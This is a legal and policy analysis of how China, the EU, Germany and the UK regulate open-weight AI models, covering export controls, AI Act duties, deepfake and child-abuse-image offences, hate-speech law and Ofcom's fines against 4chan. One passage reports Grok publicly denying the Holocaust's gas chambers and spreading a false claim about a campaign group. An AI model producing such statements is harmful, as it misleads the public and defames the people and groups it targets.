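Since R1 came out, people have wondered whether the Chinese government would stop companies from publishing such models. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading this as a final decision, because in the same speech Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

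On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) also requires companies to register before they export any of these technologies, starting immediately and lasting until the revised list takes effect.

The proposal is lenient towards open releases. It excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so it does not apply to R1's existing weights. For new releases, the ministry promised automatic licences, approved in most cases as soon as a company applies, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

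Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises further details from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft covers large models that meet any of three thresholds:

- more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the second threshold. The draft would bar companies from exporting models trained on what China calls "core data", the data it considers most important to national security, and would restrict models trained on the less sensitive "important data" whatever their size. According to the same account, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them abroad.

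China has therefore added an administrative step but has not banned the release of open weights. The step matters because a government that requires registration learns about a release in advance and can later make approval harder to get. It would have to do so before publication, because developers lose control once the weights are public (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

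The Chinese proposal and the Berlin notice address almost opposite risks. Kamp objected to an app that sends German data to China, not to the transfer of weights to Germany. The Chinese ministries would exempt apps, websites and API access from the controls, because the model stays on the company's servers, but would treat installing a restricted model abroad as an export. They justified the controls by citing threats such as AI-written malicious code and attacks on critical infrastructure. They did not mention the possibility that foreigners might retrain Chinese models to criticise the Communist Party.

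DeepSeek has since set its own conditions for publishing weights, in a policy released on 3 December 2026. It will approve a model's online service and its open release separately. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before an open release, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters on its servers, because the download does not include them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

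DeepSeek will compare each model with the best open-weight model and the best closed models in each of these areas. A model weaker than the best open one can go through the standard procedure, on the assumption that it gives attackers little they can't already get. A model that matches or exceeds the best open one needs approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. If it also reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if an internal analysis shows a sufficient safety margin.

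ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether the company has withheld a model for safety, for commercial reasons or at an official's request. People who want to run DeepSeek's most capable future models may have to use its servers in China, where the filters and the privacy complaint would apply again.

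## European Union: the AI Act and national hate-speech law

The Berlin commissioner used privacy law against DeepSeek's app, but the EU also has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act of 2024. Most of its duties fall on companies that supply AI, and few apply to a person who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and runs it at home. The Act has no general rule about the opinions a model may express, so limits on hateful output come from each member state's criminal law.

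### Who has duties under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with what people need to use it, such as an app or a web page. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system, except for a personal, non-professional activity. A member of the invented Enclave who asks the chatbot on her own laptop about marriage is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer. The Enclave's school would be a deployer, because teaching is a professional activity.

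The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk (such as systems that mark exams), have transparency duties (such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine), or involve practices that Article 5 prohibits. If the Enclave's school used its model to mark exams, an open licence would not exempt the system, although the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027.

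The AI Act's first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. They cover, among other things, seriously harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, and scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. An assistant that tells a wife to ask her husband's permission before taking a job probably breaks none of them. To rule otherwise, a court would have to find that the assistant had materially distorted her behaviour and was likely to cause her significant harm. The Enclave would come closer to a breach if its elders used the model to rank families by piety and refused school places to the lowest-ranked.

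### The exemption for open models

General-purpose models have their own rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for them. A model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic) and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much. The provider of such a model must:

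- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to businesses that build on the model;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first three duties. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, in addition to the other duties.

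Even these extra duties hardly cover opinions. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks providers to assess four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model could do well on all four and still insult people who have left the Enclave. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers much the same risks.

To count as open source, a model needs a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists terms that disqualify a licence, including a ban on commercial use, a limit on the number of users and a compulsory commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3's revenue threshold would probably disqualify it. However, a licence may contain proportionate and non-discriminatory safeguards against high-risk uses. Some rules in BLOOM's licence, such as the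 ban on exploiting minors, fit that description, but its requirement to label all generated text is harder to justify as a safeguard. The EU allows some use restrictions but does not help developers enforce them.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act does not define how much someone has to change a model to become the provider of a new one. The European Commission thinks this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

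FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so comparing the numbers of tokens is enough.

Suppose the Enclave's 8-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The programmers collect 5,000 sermons of 8,000 tokens each and train the model on them three times, for a total of 120 million tokens.

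| | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| The Enclave's fine-tuning | 120 million | 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

The fine-tuning used 0.0008% of the original model's training computation and would have to be about 42,000 times larger to reach the threshold. That would require more than 200 million sermons, at three passes each. If the programmers could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the guidelines would replace the threshold with a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the fine-tuning would still fall short by a factor of about 5,800.

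GPT-4chan was an unusually large fine-tune, but it would also have fallen far short of the threshold. If its 130 million posts averaged 50 tokens, Kilcher used about 6.5 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the roughly 400 billion used to train GPT-J. GPT-J would probably not count as a general-purpose model anyway, because training it took only about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

The test is a poor guide to changes in a model's values because it was not designed to detect them. Perplexity's retrained R1 gave different political answers but was about as good at mathematics as before. The test is reasonable for the Act's purpose, since EU officials would gain little from paperwork by thousands of hobbyists. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do must document only their own changes and data, unless the original model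 posed systemic risk, in which case they take on all the duties that apply to such models.

A provider's duties also depend on whether it places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The guidelines count both uploads to a hub and physical copies, so handing out memory sticks would not in itself avoid the Act. It is less clear whether a religious community that gives a model to its members is acting commercially, though a monthly fee would make that more likely.

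A business can replace the developer as a model's provider, even without retraining it, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the business builds the model into a product there anyway. All this is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une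 série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The EU asked AI developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests came a few weeks after security incidents at several large AI laboratories. There is no sign that the requests concerned models' opinions.

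On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall of an open-weight model would not reach the copies people have already downloaded. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code of practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards.

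As of early December 2026, the European Commission is not known to have fined a provider or recalled a model under these powers. Before the powers took effect, it said that technical discussions with providers would remain its first choice. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### The ban on tools for sexual deepfakes

The first amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). They delayed the high-risk rules and added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December. The first bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the second bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators agreed on the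 changes after an outcry over nude images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Companies that break an Article 5 prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets different tests for suppliers and users. A supplier breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the material "without requiring significant technical modification". A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

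For open-weight image models, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of pictures probably counts. Adding a ready-made adapter, like those on Civitai, takes far less effort, and a court might decide that the developer should have expected it. The law's introductory recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, mention cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards. If people get around these, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on whether it released the system as open source. A developer that cannot update people's copies might therefore only have to publish a safer version.

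The ban on use has a large gap because it applies to deployers, and the amendments did not change the definition of "deployer", which excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes nude images of a colleague on his own computer, only for himself, is probably not a deployer. A prosecutor could argue that someone who builds a tool to make such images puts it "into service", which under the Act can include supplying it for one's own use, but that argument is untested.

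According to the recitals, criminal law may cover the same conduct. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make and publish sexual deepfakes. It does not require them to punish people who keep the deepfakes private, but they may go further. Britain has gone further on child abuse material by making it an offence to possess the image generator itself.

### Germany's offences of incitement and banned symbols

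A joint decision from 2008 requires EU countries to punish public incitement to racial, ethnic or religious hatred, but each country writes its own offences. Germany's offences apply to what a person does with a text or picture, whether that person made it or had a model generate it.

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to incite hatred or violence against national, racial, religious or ethnic groups, or other parts of the population. It is also a crime to attack human dignity by maliciously abusing such groups, or to publicly deny the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the peace. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

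For a generated text that incites hatred against a protected group, the result depends mainly on who is meant to see it:

| What the user does with the text | Offence under section 130? |
|---|---|
| Reads it alone and keeps it | No |
| Generates it in order to publish it | Yes |
| Sends it to a few friends who are not expected to pass it on | Usually not |
| Gives it to someone under 18 | Yes |
| Posts it on a public website | Yes |

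Section 86a, on the symbols of banned organisations such as the Nazi party, also distinguishes private from public use. It punishes people who distribute a swastika or display one publicly, or who produce or stock material containing one to do either. Someone who generates a swastika and looks at it at home commits no offence under this section. The law also exempts uses in art, research, teaching and reporting, so a history teacher can put a generated Nazi poster in a lesson.

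Cases involving closed groups are harder to judge. In 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt refused to put police officers on trial for sharing Nazi symbols and hateful material in private chat groups. The court did not regard this as distribution, because the members knew each other and the evidence did not show that they expected the material to spread beyond the groups. The Enclave could not easily rely on that ruling for an assistant with five thousand users, since no one can control what so many people pass on.

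Some of the assistant's answers would be lawful even in public, such as the advice that a wife should ask her husband's permission, which is an opinion about marriage. But in 2020 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne held that section 130 also protects women, in the case of a man whose website called them inferior people. If the assistant told girls at the Enclave's school that women are inferior, the school could be committing an offence under the rule about minors, even without publishing anything. If the assistant names former members and calls them traitors, they might instead complain of insult or defamation, which are separate offences.

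A model cannot commit a crime, and section 130 requires intent, so prosecutors have to find a person who at least accepted the likely result. Intent is easiest to show for someone who reads an answer and then posts it. The operator of a public chatbot could plausibly say that a single hateful answer was unexpected, but not if it had instructed the chatbot to doubt the Holocaust, as Gab did with Arya. The developer of the original open-weight model would normally be too remote from the offence to be liable.

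Lawyers could also argue over whether the model file itself is illegal content. Gorwa and Veale note that language models memorise some of their training text, at least 1% of it for GPT-J. They compare a model that readily reproduces an illegal text to a compressed file containing it, and think a host could be liable for either. If the Enclave's model recited a sermon that incited hatred, a prosecutor could therefore try to treat distributing the file as distributing the sermon. The comparison is weaker for a model that composes new hateful sentences, because those sentences aren't stored in it.

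Critics of these laws worry about how far the police will go. In November 2024 officers searched the home of a man in Bavaria who had shared a picture calling the economy minister an idiot. Prosecutors were also investigating another of his posts as possible incitement. Supporters can answer that German courts publish their reasons and sometimes rule for the accused, as in Frankfurt. But the Bavarian search also shows how a public post could lead the police to a private model on its owner's computer.

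### Grok's statements in French and German proceedings

In November 2025 Grok replied in French to a post on X by a convicted Holocaust denier. It wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus rather than mass murder. Grok later withdrew the statement. French ministers reported the statement to the Paris prosecutor, and two human rights organisations filed complaints. In France, publicly denying the Holocaust is punishable by up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine.

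The prosecutor added Grok's statements to an existing investigation of X. In February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris office and summoned Musk for questioning. By then the inquiry also covered sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. No court had yet decided whether a company or its managers can be guilty of denying the Holocaust through a chatbot, and intent is likely to be a central issue.

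Civil courts can act without proof of intent. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg temporarily barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that the campaign group Campact received its money from taxpayers. The court attributed the statement to xAI, which ran the account that posted it.

Both proceedings concerned public posts from an account run by a known company. xAI published the weights of an older version, Grok 2.5, in August 2025. If a user in Lyon ran that model offline and it denied the Holocaust, there would be no public statement to prosecute, and xAI could not correct the answer.

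### Model hubs under the Digital Services Act

Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model is its uploader, not the hub that stores it, so a hub does not have to write documentation for every model. The hub's main duties come from the Digital Services Act, the EU law under which the Berlin commissioner sent her notice to the app stores.

That Act treats a hub as a host. Member states cannot require the hub to search all its files for illegal material, and it is generally not liable for a user's upload until it knows that the upload is illegal, when it must act quickly or risk liability. The hub must let people report illegal content and must give uploaders reasons when it removes something. Platforms must also handle complaints and cooperate with out-of-court dispute bodies, like the one available to Hugging Face's users, unless the company has fewer than 50 staff and no more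 than €10 million in turnover. This exemption would probably have covered Civitai in 2023.

The strictest duties, such as annual risk assessments and outside audits, apply only to platforms that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face published no figure, but Gorwa and Veale cite an estimate of 18 million visits a month worldwide. They explain that user counts understate a hub's influence because a few developers download a model and build it into products that many other people use. X is above the threshold, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating it over Grok's sexual images (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

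A notice to a hub is most effective when the material is obviously illegal. The new ban should help with "nudify" tools on Hugging Face's Spaces, because each is a complete AI system with a clear purpose. An adapter that imitates an actress is harder to deal with, because it can also make innocent pictures and the ban covers systems rather than their parts. A general language model is harder still, because nearly any of them can write something that breaks section 130 if given the right prompt.

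## United Kingdom: a possession offence for image generators and fines on 4chan

In April 2026 Parliament made it an offence to possess an AI model made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, even if the owner never shares the model. By contrast, someone who generates a hateful text and keeps it at home usually commits no crime under Germany's hate-speech laws. British regulators have also fined the website 4chan under the Online Safety Act, but its American owner refuses to pay.

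### The offence in section 72

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds the offence to the law of England and Wales. The next two sections create similar offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland. Once section 72 is in force, it will be a crime to:

- make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them;
- possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

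A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights are information in electronic form, so the offence can apply to a complete image model or to a small adapter like those on Civitai. A website that makes images on request can count as a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The images include photographs and realistic fakes. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they also include some drawings, which the Scottish version leaves out. A model adapted to make sexualised cartoons of children could therefore be illegal in England but not under the equivalent offence in Scotland.

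It was already a crime to make, possess or share child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not to have a model fine-tuned to produce them. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) explains that offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results to others. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online, discovered an anonymous web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. The IWF later reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

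An accused person has a defence if they can prove one of the following:

- They did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. This applies to possession and supply.
- Someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- They were acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
- They were working for an intelligence agency or for Ofcom, the communications regulator, as part of its official functions.

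The first defence could matter to people who download files with uninformative names, such as the copies of Civitai's models on Hugging Face. The list has no general exception for academic research, but another part of the Act lets a minister authorise organisations to possess these models for purposes such as testing.

A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and, on finding out, promptly removes it or blocks access. This protection covers any service available over the internet, so it includes model hubs. A hub therefore has a strong reason to act on a report but no duty under this section to search its other files. Australia's standard for model distribution platforms also relies heavily on what the hub knows.

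The offence applies to British nationals abroad as if they had acted in England or Wales. A British national who keeps such a model on a laptop in Spain could face prosecution at home, even if Spanish law allows this. The offence also applies to companies and associations formed under British law. A manager who agrees to the organisation's offence, or deliberately ignores it, is guilty too.

All this depends on ministers bringing section 72 into force. Section 255 of the Act leaves most start dates to them. The first regulations brought only certain provisions into force, on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. As of early December 2026, section 72 has no known start date, and no prosecutions under it are known.

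### Why the offence applies to a file at home

Licences and takedowns have little effect on a man who gets an abusive adapter on a memory stick and runs it offline. Section 72 makes it a crime for him to keep the file once he knows or should suspect what it is, no matter how many people passed it on before him or what licence terms they left out. Prosecutors don't have to show that he made any images with it. Without this offence, he could delete every image and keep the model to make more. Police who found only the model would have nothing to charge him with unless the images used to train it were still on the computer.

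The offence also lets the state search the man's home, take his computer and imprison him, whereas a developer can at most end his licence or sue him.

### Proving what a model was made for

Prosecutors must prove that someone made or adapted the model to create abuse images. A general image model can often produce such images, but that alone does not make it illegal to own. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse. If someone makes abuse images with an unmodified general model, prosecutors can charge them over the images but probably not over the model.

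Investigators may find good evidence of a model's purpose in material such as its training pictures and captions, a seller's advertisement or messages between buyers. They can also test the model. If it produces abuse images in response to innocent requests, and the original model does not, someone has probably trained it to do so. If it produces them only when asked explicitly, the result is much weaker evidence, because the original model might do the same.

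The offence is harder to apply to adapters that imitate one person. A father might use holiday photographs of his daughter to make an adapter for illustrating a picture book. Another man might use the same photographs to make one that he plans to combine with a sexual adapter. The two files could be almost identical, but only the second man made his to help create abuse images. If he had instead downloaded the father's adapter, it is doubtful that he would possess a thing "made or adapted" for abuse, at least until he altered it.

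Similarly, someone who removes an image model's safeguards to make lawful adult pornography has adapted the model, but not for making images of children. A broader offence covering every model *capable* of producing abuse images would be easier to prove, but it would criminalise many artists and hobbyists. The narrow wording is sensible, although it leaves some dangerous models legal to own.

### Finding the file

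The offence does not make private computers easier to inspect. The same Act gives British border officers a new power to require travellers to unlock their devices, but only if the officers reasonably suspect that a device contains abuse images. Software then takes about 15 seconds to check the device against a national database of images the police have already found.

According to the factsheet, this scan detects only known images, so it would miss models and new images. The police could add the hashes of known models, but these would match only exact copies. A traveller who refuses, without a reasonable excuse, to unlock a device can be arrested. Officers then seize the device for a full examination, which might find a model.

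In the government's trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent and found useful intelligence on 70% of them. That rate may not hold for travellers in general, especially if officers chose people they already had reason to suspect.

Police are probably more likely to find these models while investigating something else. A buyer may share an image, a seller may keep payment records, or a victim may recognise herself. Encryption can still stop police from reading a seized computer, but British law lets them demand the password with a formal notice. Refusing can mean up to five years in prison in child indecency cases.

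Section 72 will therefore probably be most useful against people who trade models, and as an extra charge against people whom police already suspect. Someone who trains a model alone, keeps it offline and shares nothing will usually go undetected. The same is true of people who possess abuse images, and few people see that as a reason to legalise possession.

### Nudification tools

The Act also covers "nudification" tools, like the services that blocked Australian users. The government's overview of the Act describes this offence as "making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply" such a tool and does not mention possession. The title of the Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), also mentions only making and supplying.

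The difference matters mainly to someone who downloads a finished tool:

| What a person does | Generator of child abuse images | Nudification tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trains or adapts it at home | Offence | Offence |
| Sells it or gives it away | Offence | Offence |
| Downloads a finished copy and keeps it | Offence | Apparently no offence |
| Makes an image with it | Offence under older law | Offence under a 2025 law if the adult shown has not consented |

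A prosecutor could try to close the gap in the third row by arguing that downloading a tool makes a new copy of it. English courts have accepted a similar argument about indecent photographs of children. But Parliament listed possession separately in section 72, which suggests it did not regard possession as a form of making.

The same Act does make it a crime to possess certain pornography of adults, including images of strangulation. *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 6 November. It can therefore be a crime to keep a staged picture of two consenting actors, but apparently not to keep a program that makes fake nude images of colleagues. Using the program on a colleague without her consent is a crime. That rule addresses the harm more directly, but police can seldom enforce it unless the user shows somebody the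 picture.

Both image-generator offences apply to individuals and companies, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The Act also gives online platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent, and individuals can face criminal charges if their company fails to comply.

### Chatbots

Chatbots raised a different legal problem, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers search engines and services where users see what other users post. Ofcom had indicated that the Act probably covered AI-generated content already, but doubts remained. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the new Act addresses this by creating an offence of developing or offering a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, and by letting a minister make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content.

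As Clyde & Co describes it, the new offence covers people who develop chatbots or make them available, so it would not normally apply to someone who only talks to one. A person who fine-tunes a chatbot at home might count as developing it. The minister's power could matter more, because it lets ministers add duties without a new Act. However, regulations written for companies would be hard to apply to a file on a private laptop.

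### Ofcom's case against 4chan

Someone leaked LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on its posts. 4chan is a public website with a known owner, so Ofcom found it easily. 4chan told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them (1.4 million) in Britain. Its owner, 4chan Community Support LLC, has no staff, offices or servers outside the United States.

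The Online Safety Act requires services like 4chan to assess the risk that British users will encounter illegal content, to explain in their terms how they protect people from it, and to keep children from seeing pornography by checking users' ages. The first assessments were due by 16 March 2025. On 14 April Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment, and on 10 June, having received no answer, it opened an investigation. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the penalties that followed:

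| Date | Breach | Fine | Further daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Failing to answer two requests for information | £20,000 | £100, for up to 60 days |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks | £450,000 | £500, until 1 June at the latest |
| 19 March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200, until 1 June at the latest |
| 19 March 2026 | Nothing in its terms about protection from illegal content | £20,000 | £100, until 1 June at the latest |

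The first daily penalty reached its limit of £6,000. The others began after a deadline of 2 April and could have added as much as £48,000. The fines and daily penalties together could leave 4chan owing £594,000, far below the legal maximum of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom fined 4chan for failing to answer information requests, assess risks, explain its user protections and check ages. None of the fines was for an opinion. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) compares its rules to those that stop foreign companies from selling unsafe toys to British children. It adds that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

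4chan refused to pay the £520,000 it owed from March, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that when Ofcom renewed its demand, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as he had done before.

### The lawsuit in Washington

In August 2025, 4chan and the company that runs Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that its demands violated their constitutional rights and asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them.

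Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but the judge held that Ofcom was regulating them, which private businesses do not do. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes his explanation that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

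Ofcom won the case, but the ruling did not help it collect the fines. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), the judge left open whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. 4chan could raise the First Amendment as a defence if Ofcom asked an American court to enforce the fines. The judge also noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the Constitution, citing a 1995 decision not to enforce a British libel judgment, and that they need not enforce foreign penalties at all.

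On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money". In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, called this an admission that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. Dawes did not go that far, but Byrne's reading is roughly right in practice for a company with no assets in Britain.

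Other providers have also left Ofcom's fines unpaid. By early October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, gave these figures in a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). He explained that most of the early cases concerned small foreign services. To collect from them, Ofcom has to find the people responsible and their assets, then persuade a local court to recognise a British judgment. Some had registered in countries where companies have to disclose little about themselves.

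Unpaid fines are a poor measure of whether the Act changes what sites do. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report that four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors, as Civitai did without a fine, while three were running unchanged. Blocking British visitors achieves the Act's aim of protecting people in Britain. Other sites have complied. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a pornography provider it was fining £730,000 had introduced age checks, and nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had them by March. Byrne himself writes that of about 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's demands, only four refused, all of them his clients. A site that wants British customers has a reason to comply even if Ofcom could never collect a fine.

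### Blocking by internet providers

Ofcom can also ask a British court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies or advertisers to stop serving a site, or order internet providers to block it. Providers typically block a site by refusing to look up its address or carry traffic to it. These orders apply to companies in Britain, so Ofcom does not need the cooperation of an American court. Ofcom does not appear to have applied for such an order against 4chan so far.

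A block would probably keep out many casual British visitors, but others could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer in another country. Byrne, who represents 4chan, writes that the site has already taken this into account, and that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan but not to make it help.

Ofcom can seek an order only while a site is breaking its duties. A site that blocks British visitors is no longer breaking them, so Ofcom cannot use an order to make it pay an old fine or to prevent it from returning. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders for both purposes and make temporary orders easier to get. He also wanted a clear power to extend an order to copies of a blocked site at new addresses without going back to court.

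*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Act's supporters consider Ofcom slow and timid, while critics complain that the Act leads platforms to remove too much and discourages small, low-risk forums. Faster blocking would address the supporters' complaint but worsen the problems critics describe, and it would give a later government a quicker way to block a site it disliked. According to Tsai, two US bills would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

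Blocking has even less effect on open-weight models than on websites. A British user who loses access to 4chan misses new posts every day, but a person who has downloaded a model no longer needs the hub it came from. If the invented Enclave ran a website in the United States where members posted the assistant's answers, Ofcom could seek to have it blocked in Britain. The block would not affect households that run the model offline. The Online Safety Act does not cover a woman talking to a model on her own laptop, because it regulates services and she is not providing one.

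### Could the offence cover extremist text?

Since section 72 applies to a private file and Ofcom's powers do not, Parliament might consider copying it for models fine-tuned to produce extremist text. Existing British offences already cover part of this:

- Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, it is a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, such as bomb-making instructions, without a reasonable excuse.
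- Section 57 of the same Act covers possession of any article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose.
- The Terrorism Act 2006 punishes people who encourage terrorism publicly or distribute publications that encourage it. It also covers possession of such publications with a view to distributing them.

A model kept for planning an attack could be an article under section 57. A model that can reproduce a bomb-making manual from its training data might count as a record of that information under section 58, although no known ruling has tested this. The main gap is a model fine-tuned to write propaganda that only its owner reads.

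The analogy with section 72 is weak here. Possessing an abuse image is already a crime, so banning models for making them extends an existing prohibition from the images to the tool, but British law does not generally punish people for privately possessing propaganda. In 2008 the Court of Appeal overturned the section 57 convictions of five young men who had collected extremist material, because the jury had not been told to look for a direct connection between the material and an act of terrorism. If Parliament banned the propaganda model, a person could go to prison for possessing it even though its output is legal to keep.

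A jury would also find it harder to decide what such a model was for. Jurors can usually recognise an abuse image by looking at it, but whether a text encourages terrorism depends on who is likely to read it and how they will understand it. That test is hard to apply to text that nobody else will see. The same paragraph might be a recruiter's pitch, a passage in a novel, or a researcher's example for training a filter. Section 58 treats journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, and a new offence would need at least the same exceptions.

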